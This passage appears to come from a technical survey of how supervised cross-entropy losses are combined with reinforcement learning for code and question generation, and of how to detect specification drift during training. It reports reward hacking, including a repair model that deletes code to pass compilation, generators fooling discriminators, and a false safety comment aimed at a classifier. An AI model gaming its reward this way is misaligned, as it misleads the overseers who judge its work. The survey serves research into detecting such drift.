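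The sorting results show specification drift clearly. When the generator was trained on the discriminator's score alone, 14.1% of its outputs were in ascending order but wrong. Adding cross-entropy reduced this to 0.7%. It helped much less on code, raising BLEU by about 1.5 points on the paired data and hardly at all on the unpaired data. In a third task, restoring sentences from a simple artificial grammar, adding cross-entropy left BLEU almost unchanged and lowered the share of grammatical outputs from 98.0% to 96.5%.

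These comparisons isolate the effect of the cross-entropy term well, but only during adversarial training. Every generator had already learned to restore correct examples from versions with missing and extra tokens, so even the generator in the "discriminator" row had a supervised warm-up. That warm-up may explain the small gain on code, since a generator that already copies most of a function is less likely to drift from it. BLEU scores also can't show whether a repair removes the vulnerability.

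The "token counts" versions, which replaced cross-entropy with a penalty on differences between how often each token appears in the input and the output, also worked and did slightly better in most columns. The discriminator did not connect the output to the input, but either term could provide that connection.

### Cross-entropy with a reward from tests

CodeRL, the system that Le and colleagues built, takes its reward from running the program: −1 if it does not compile, −0.6 if it crashes, −0.3 if it fails a test and 1 if it passes them all. The trainer subtracts the reward of a baseline program, which the generator writes by always choosing the most probable token. If the baseline does not compile, a program that runs but fails a test therefore gets −0.3 + 1, or 0.7. For each token, the update is

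(r(y) − r(baseline)) · qt · ∇ log pθ(yt | y1, …, yt−1, x)

The factor qt is the probability that CodeRL's learned predictor of test outcomes assigns, at token t, to the program's actual outcome. The tests determine whether training makes a program more or less likely, and the predictor only affects how much each token's probability changes.

Le and colleagues first trained the generator with cross-entropy alone for up to 10 passes through the data, then with the cross-entropy and reinforcement learning losses weighted equally. The table shows the effect of removing either loss from this later stage, measured as the percentage of APPS problems solved in one attempt and in five.

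| Losses after the warm-up | GPT-Neo, one | GPT-Neo, five | CodeT5, one | CodeT5, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.12 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.10 | 1.92 | 1.50 | 2.26 |
| Cross-entropy, also on the generator's own samples | 1.12 | 2.06 | 1.76 | 2.66 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.18 | 2.04 | 1.64 | 2.56 |
| Both | 1.44 | 2.28 | 2.20 | 3.10 |

The last two rows differ only in the cross-entropy term, which improved both models on both measures. For CodeT5, reinforcement learning alone did worse than stopping after the warm-up. Le and colleagues attribute this to vanishing gradients. A likely cause is that most sampled programs and most baseline programs fail a test, so both receive a reward of −0.3 and the difference between their rewards is zero. Cross-entropy still provides a gradient in that case.

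Cross-entropy alone was even worse for CodeT5, although the training loss kept improving, which suggests that the model was memorising its training problems. In the row with the generator's own samples, the model was trained on every sample as if it were correct, even if it failed the tests. For CodeT5, this recovered more than a third of the difference between cross-entropy alone and both losses. For GPT-Neo, it also recovered more than a third with five attempts, but almost nothing with one. Some of the gain from adding reinforcement learning may therefore come from training on more varied programs, not from the rewards.

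These differences are small in absolute terms. CodeT5 solved 100 of the 5,000 test problems after the warm-up, 82 with reinforcement learning alone and 110 with both losses. The gain of ten over the warm-up consists of 14 more interview-level problems and four fewer introductory ones, and could easily be chance. The gap of 28 between reinforcement learning with and without cross-entropy is less likely to be chance.

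Cross-entropy did not make up for a badly designed reward. Without the factor qt, CodeT5 solved 1.62% of problems in one attempt, and without subtracting the baseline it solved 1.36%. Le and colleagues apparently kept the cross-entropy loss in both cases, yet both results are below the 2.00% that CodeT5 reached before reinforcement learning.

### Compilation rewards and later code systems

CompCoder, a system by Wang and colleagues, also combines the two kinds of training but alternates between them. After supervised fine-tuning, each cycle has a reinforcement learning phase followed by a supervised phase. In the first phase, PPO trains the generator with a reward of 1 for code that compiles and −1 for code that does not, minus a KL penalty. In the second, the generator trains on reference programs with cross-entropy while a discriminator attached to it learns to predict which programs compile.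 These two supervised losses are added without weights, and the discriminator's loss also updates the generator's parameters.

The main task was to complete Python functions whose last 25 to 45 tokens were missing. On average, CompCoder raised the share of completed functions that compile from 44.18% to 89.18%. For functions written from English descriptions, it raised the share from 70.3% to 96.2%. The table shows the ablation with 25 missing tokens. Edit similarity is higher when fewer character changes would turn the output into the original code, and 100 is an exact match.

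| Training and selection | Edit similarity | Compiles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.47 | 46.84 |
| Discriminator loss added | 65.46 | 64.88 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 64.71 | 76.48 |
| Both added | 64.43 | 83.14 |
| Both added, and the discriminator picks the output | 64.53 | 94.48 |

Edit similarity hardly changed, so the higher compilation rate did not come from replacing the completions with something unrelated. However, the ablation never removes cross-entropy from the later training, so it can't show whether the term prevented drift. Wang and colleagues say they included it to stop the KL penalty from fluctuating too much. They also used more direct safeguards, requiring the generator to write a minimum number of tokens and counting a completion made only of blank spaces as a failure. They did not run tests, so some of the code that compiles may still be wrong.

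*CoRoVA* (2025) compares losses for training a code-completion model that receives a compressed form of code retrieved from elsewhere in the project. It reports that training on cross-entropy alone made completions worse. Training on a simple policy-gradient loss alone did no better than leaving out the retrieved code, and the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens, grew out of control. Only a carefully balanced combination of three losses consistently improved completions. The policy-gradient loss had no baseline to reduce its noise, so its failure when used alone is weak evidence that reinforcement learning needs cross-entropy.

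*CodeForge-MA* (2026) describes a version of the combined loss in which the reward is the share of unit tests passed. Training uses only cross-entropy for a set number of steps, then adds the PPO loss with a scheduled coefficient. The cross-entropy covers only the tokens of the answer. In preliminary experiments where it also covered the instructions, the model learned to repeat the prompt's description instead of writing the function, and solved noticeably fewer problems. A supervised loss can therefore also cause drift if it covers the wrong tokens.

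### A discriminator reward that lowered human ratings

The clearest negative result comes from a system that writes questions instead of code. In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) trained a generator to write a question whose answer is marked in a given passage. After supervised training, they continued with a policy gradient and kept the maximum-likelihood objective, which is the same as supervised cross-entropy. They do not give its weight.

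They used three rewards, alone and in combination:

- The discriminator's reward is its estimated probability that a person wrote the question. The discriminator also receives the passage and the answer, so it has the full specification.
- The question-answering reward is the score of a separate model that tries to find the marked answer from the generated question.
- The language-model reward is higher for questions whose wording a separate language model finds more probable.

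Three workers rated 300 questions from 1 to 5 for fluency and for relevance to the passage and answer.

| Questions | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Question-answering and language-model rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Those two rewards and a retrained discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Written by people | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Reinforcement learning made the questions less fluent and less relevant, even with the supervised term. But most of the decline occurred without the discriminator. Adding the discriminator lowered fluency by a further 0.16 and raised relevance by 0.07. Hosking and Riedel did not report human ratings for a generator trained on the discriminator's reward alone.

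For the question-answering and language-model rewards, the paper's diagnosis is that the scores identify very bad questions but do not separate mediocre questions from good ones. Across the rated questions, the correlation was 0.439 between the question-answering score and relevance, and 0.355 between the language-model score and fluency. The generator could therefore raise its reward without writing better questions. For a passage about the founders of the Methodist church, the generator trained on the question-answering reward wrote "who in anglicans ?", which points to where the answer is but is not a proper question. The one trained on the language-model reward kept repeating a phrase from the passage.

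Hosking and Riedel conclude that the discriminator never learned to usefully distinguish real questions from generated ones, so its reward mostly added noise. The automatic measurements suggest that noise is not the whole explanation. They are reported as changes relative to the generator before reinforcement learning, and a lower test-set loss means the generator assigns higher probability to human questions.

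| Reward | Questions that fool the discriminator (points) | BLEU | Test-set loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering and language model | +2.9 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Fixed discriminator | +2.5 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Retrained discriminator | +10.8 | −2.7 | +6.4 |
| All three, retrained discriminator | +10.0 | −2.4 | +1.0 |

When a retrained discriminator provided the only reward, the generator fooled it considerably more often, so training did find something that the discriminator responded to. But the generator's output became less similar to the human questions, and the test-set loss rose even though the supervised term was included to keep it low.

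Every version included the supervised term, so the experiment can't show whether the questions would have been even worse without it. It does show that the term is not sufficient. The dataset has only one reference question for each passage and answer, and the models were small by current standards. Chi and colleagues later got better results from a discriminator's reward with much larger models, using supervised training only as a warm-up, and found in an ablation that the warm-up mattered. Hosking and Riedel suggest using the scores to filter or rank finished questions rather than to train the generator, so that it can't learn the scores' weaknesses.

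### Supervised losses in larger language models

OpenAI's InstructGPT models were an early large-scale use of a combined loss. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human preferences, and then used PPO to train the fine-tuned model to increase the reward model's score. The main version, PPO-ptx, also mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, which added a cross-entropy loss that helps preserve general language ability. Because most pretraining text is not an answer to a prompt, this loss protects against specification drift less directly than cross-entropy on reference programs would.

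Human judges preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The version trained without the pretraining mix also did significantly better than GPT-3, so this result does not isolate the effect of the mix.

The Chinese company Moonshot used a loss of the same name to train Kimi K2, released in 2025, but with a small set of hand-picked, high-quality examples instead of general text. It wanted to stop the model from forgetting these examples and from overfitting to the limited range of tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot says the loss substantially improved generalisation but gives no figure.

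Kimi K2's training had several other safeguards. Coding tasks used unit tests as the reward, while open-ended tasks used the model's own comparisons of its answers, and Moonshot kept updating this internal judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers. Answers that exceeded a token limit incurred a penalty. For each sampled answer, the reinforcement learning loss was

( r(x, y) − average reward − τ · log[ pθ(y | x) / pold(y | x) ] )²

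where pold is the model that wrote the answer. The loss is zero when the log ratio equals the answer's advantage divided by τ, so a larger τ means a smaller change. The supervised loss thus supplemented a limit on how far each round of training could move the model, as in the theory of Liu and colleagues, which needs both a supervised term and a KL term.

*Kimi K3* (2026) reports that a later Moonshot model also had extensive reinforcement learning after pretraining. Research notes on *Kimi K3* list three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning of nine separate expert models, and distillation of those experts into one model using that model's own outputs. In the last stage, the learning signal comes from teacher models instead of fixed reference answers.

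Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, used a cross-entropy loss that needs no references. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with an improved form of PPO and a reward for correct final answers. Whenever the model answered correctly, they also trained it on that answer with cross-entropy, at a weight of 0.1. Accuracy on a 2024 competition was 60% with this extra loss and 54% without it, a difference equivalent to nearly two of the competition's 30 problems. Three runs of the full method all reached 60% or 61%.

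This ablation isolates the extra loss, but that loss is not the usual supervised term. Ignoring differences in length, it moves the parameters along ∇ log P, where P is the model's average probability of answering correctly. As in Lin and Ie's analysis, this is the reward's gradient divided by P, so it has the same direction but is scaled up more when correct answers are rare. The loss makes better use of those rare answers but adds no information from outside the model. If a classifier's score determined which answers count as correct, the loss would reinforce the classifier's mistakes. In the running example, with a threshold of 0.85, the generator would train on C, which returns the mean, and D, the empty function.

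Learning from its own successes can also make a model settle too early on a few kinds of answer. Yue and colleagues' method ended up with lower entropy than *DAPO*, though they saw little harm in this. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports a less successful attempt to reproduce the method with a 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off after about 200 steps, while entropy fell too fast. A simpler version that kept only one of the method's other techniques did better, but it removed several parts at once, so the cross-entropy loss was not necessarily the cause of the weaker results.

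### Why the published coefficients are hard to compare

A supervised weight of 1 in one system can have less effect than a weight of 0.1 in another, partly because reward scales differ. If a trainer multiplies every reward by ten and changes nothing else, the supervised weight must also be ten times as large to keep the same balance.

The other reason is that a loss can be either summed or averaged over tokens, and for a 200-token program the sum is 200 times the average. This does not matter if the trainer treats both losses alike and the programs have similar lengths. But if the reward loss is summed and the supervised loss is averaged, a supervised weight of 0.1 amounts to a weight of only 0.0005 on the whole program's log-probability. Averaging within each program also gives a token in a 400-token reference a quarter of the weight of a token in a 100-token sample.

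In the loss that Yue and colleagues used, the supervised part's effective weight falls as the model improves. The loss averages the reward part over all tokens in the batch, but the supervised part only over tokens in correct answers. If those tokens are a fraction f of the total, the supervised part has the same effect as adding 0.1/f to the advantage of each one. As the model gets more answers right, f rises and this addition shrinks, from 1.0 when f is 10% to 0.2 when f is 50%.

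The table gives the published weights, with the weight on the reinforcement learning loss set to 1. CHORD, Zhang and colleagues' method, gradually reduces the supervised weight.

| System | Supervised examples | Weight | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRL | Reference programs | 1 | Adds up tokens in both losses; rewards differ by at most 2 |
| CompCoder | Reference programs | None, as the phases alternate | Reward is 1 or −1, less a KL penalty |
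| VAPO | The model's own correct answers | 0.1 | Averages over tokens, with a separate average for correct answers |
| CHORD | Solutions from a stronger model | 9, falling to about 0.05 | The weights on the two losses add up to 1 |

When supervised and reinforcement learning phases alternate, the amount of training in each phase, rather than a coefficient, sets the balance between the two objectives. CompCoder's reinforcement learning phase uses a random 5% of the training data and its supervised phase uses all of it, so each cycle includes about 20 times as many supervised examples as reinforcement learning examples.

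A developer who copies one of these numbers should therefore also check its effect. A simple check is to compute the gradient of each loss on the same batch and compare their sizes. If the supervised gradient is a hundredth the size of the other, the supervised term probably has very little effect. The right ratio depends on the task, so the developer still has to choose it by evaluating the generated programs.

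### Detecting drift during training

The reward can't reveal drift if it doesn't measure the specification. *CCrepairBench* (2025) reports on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to fix compile errors in C++. The full reward included a judge's assessment of whether the repair made sense. With that part set to zero, 97.0% of the model's outputs compiled but only 0.9% were genuine fixes. In 96% of the cases that compiled, the model had simply deleted code. With the full reward, 81.9% compiled and 70.8% were genuine fixes, so a developer who looked only at the compilation rate would have chosen the worse model.

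The most direct check is to test the same programs that the classifier scores, on problems outside the training set, and to keep the test results out of the reward. A small test set can miss gradual drift. With a true pass rate of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points on 100 problems and 1.4 on 1,000. Using the same problems at every checkpoint makes changes easier to detect because problem difficulty stays constant.

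For sorting, Harer and colleagues recorded both how many outputs were valid and how many were valid and also right. Recording two such rates also helps for code, where they could be the share of programs that the classifier accepts and the share that both satisfy the classifier and pass the tests. A growing gap between them means that the generator is finding programs that the classifier accepts but that do not do the task.

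Measuring a program's length takes almost no computation and needs no tests, so a developer can do it for every training prompt. It is best to compare programs with the starting model's programs for the same prompt, since some tasks need longer code than others. The average length can be misleading. If half the programs shrink from 20 lines to 2 and the other half grow to 38, the average stays at 20. The share of programs that shrank by more than half would reveal the change.

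The number of nodes in a program's syntax tree measures how much code it contains, excluding comments and blank lines. If length rises while the tree stays the same size, the generator is probably adding comments, which could be meant to influence the classifier, like the false safety comment in program E. If the tree shrinks while the compilation rate rises, the generator may be avoiding errors by writing simpler code, as in the experiment by Korbak and colleagues. Neither measurement proves drift, because a good security fix can add code and a better solution can be shorter. They also miss some failures. In the running example, tree size would reveal D, the empty function, but probably not C, since computing a mean takes about as much code as computing a median.

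To catch programs like C without tests, the developer has to measure how well they match the prompt. One method is to give a separate language model a program and ten prompts, and ask which prompt the program answers. If the generator produces the same output for every prompt, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the model can only guess, and will be right about 10% of the time. The wrong prompts should include close alternatives. If one of them asks for a mean, the model should match C to that prompt instead of the request for a median. The model should not be used in the reward, because the generator could learn to exploit it too.

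The ratings that Hosking and Riedel collected suggest a limit to automatic checks of this kind. Their scores could pick out the worst questions but not distinguish between the better ones, and a judge with the same weakness would detect a collapse but miss a gradual decline. Reading a random sample of programs at each checkpoint is slower but can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure.

The supervised loss is a poor warning of declining output quality. When Le and colleagues continued training CodeT5 on cross-entropy alone, the training loss improved while the model solved fewer new problems. Loss on unseen references can also mislead. In Hosking and Riedel's experiment, it improved slightly with the question-answering and language-model rewards, but workers rated the resulting questions as less fluent and less relevant. This can happen because the loss measures the probability that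 the generator assigns to reference answers, not the quality of the answers it writes.
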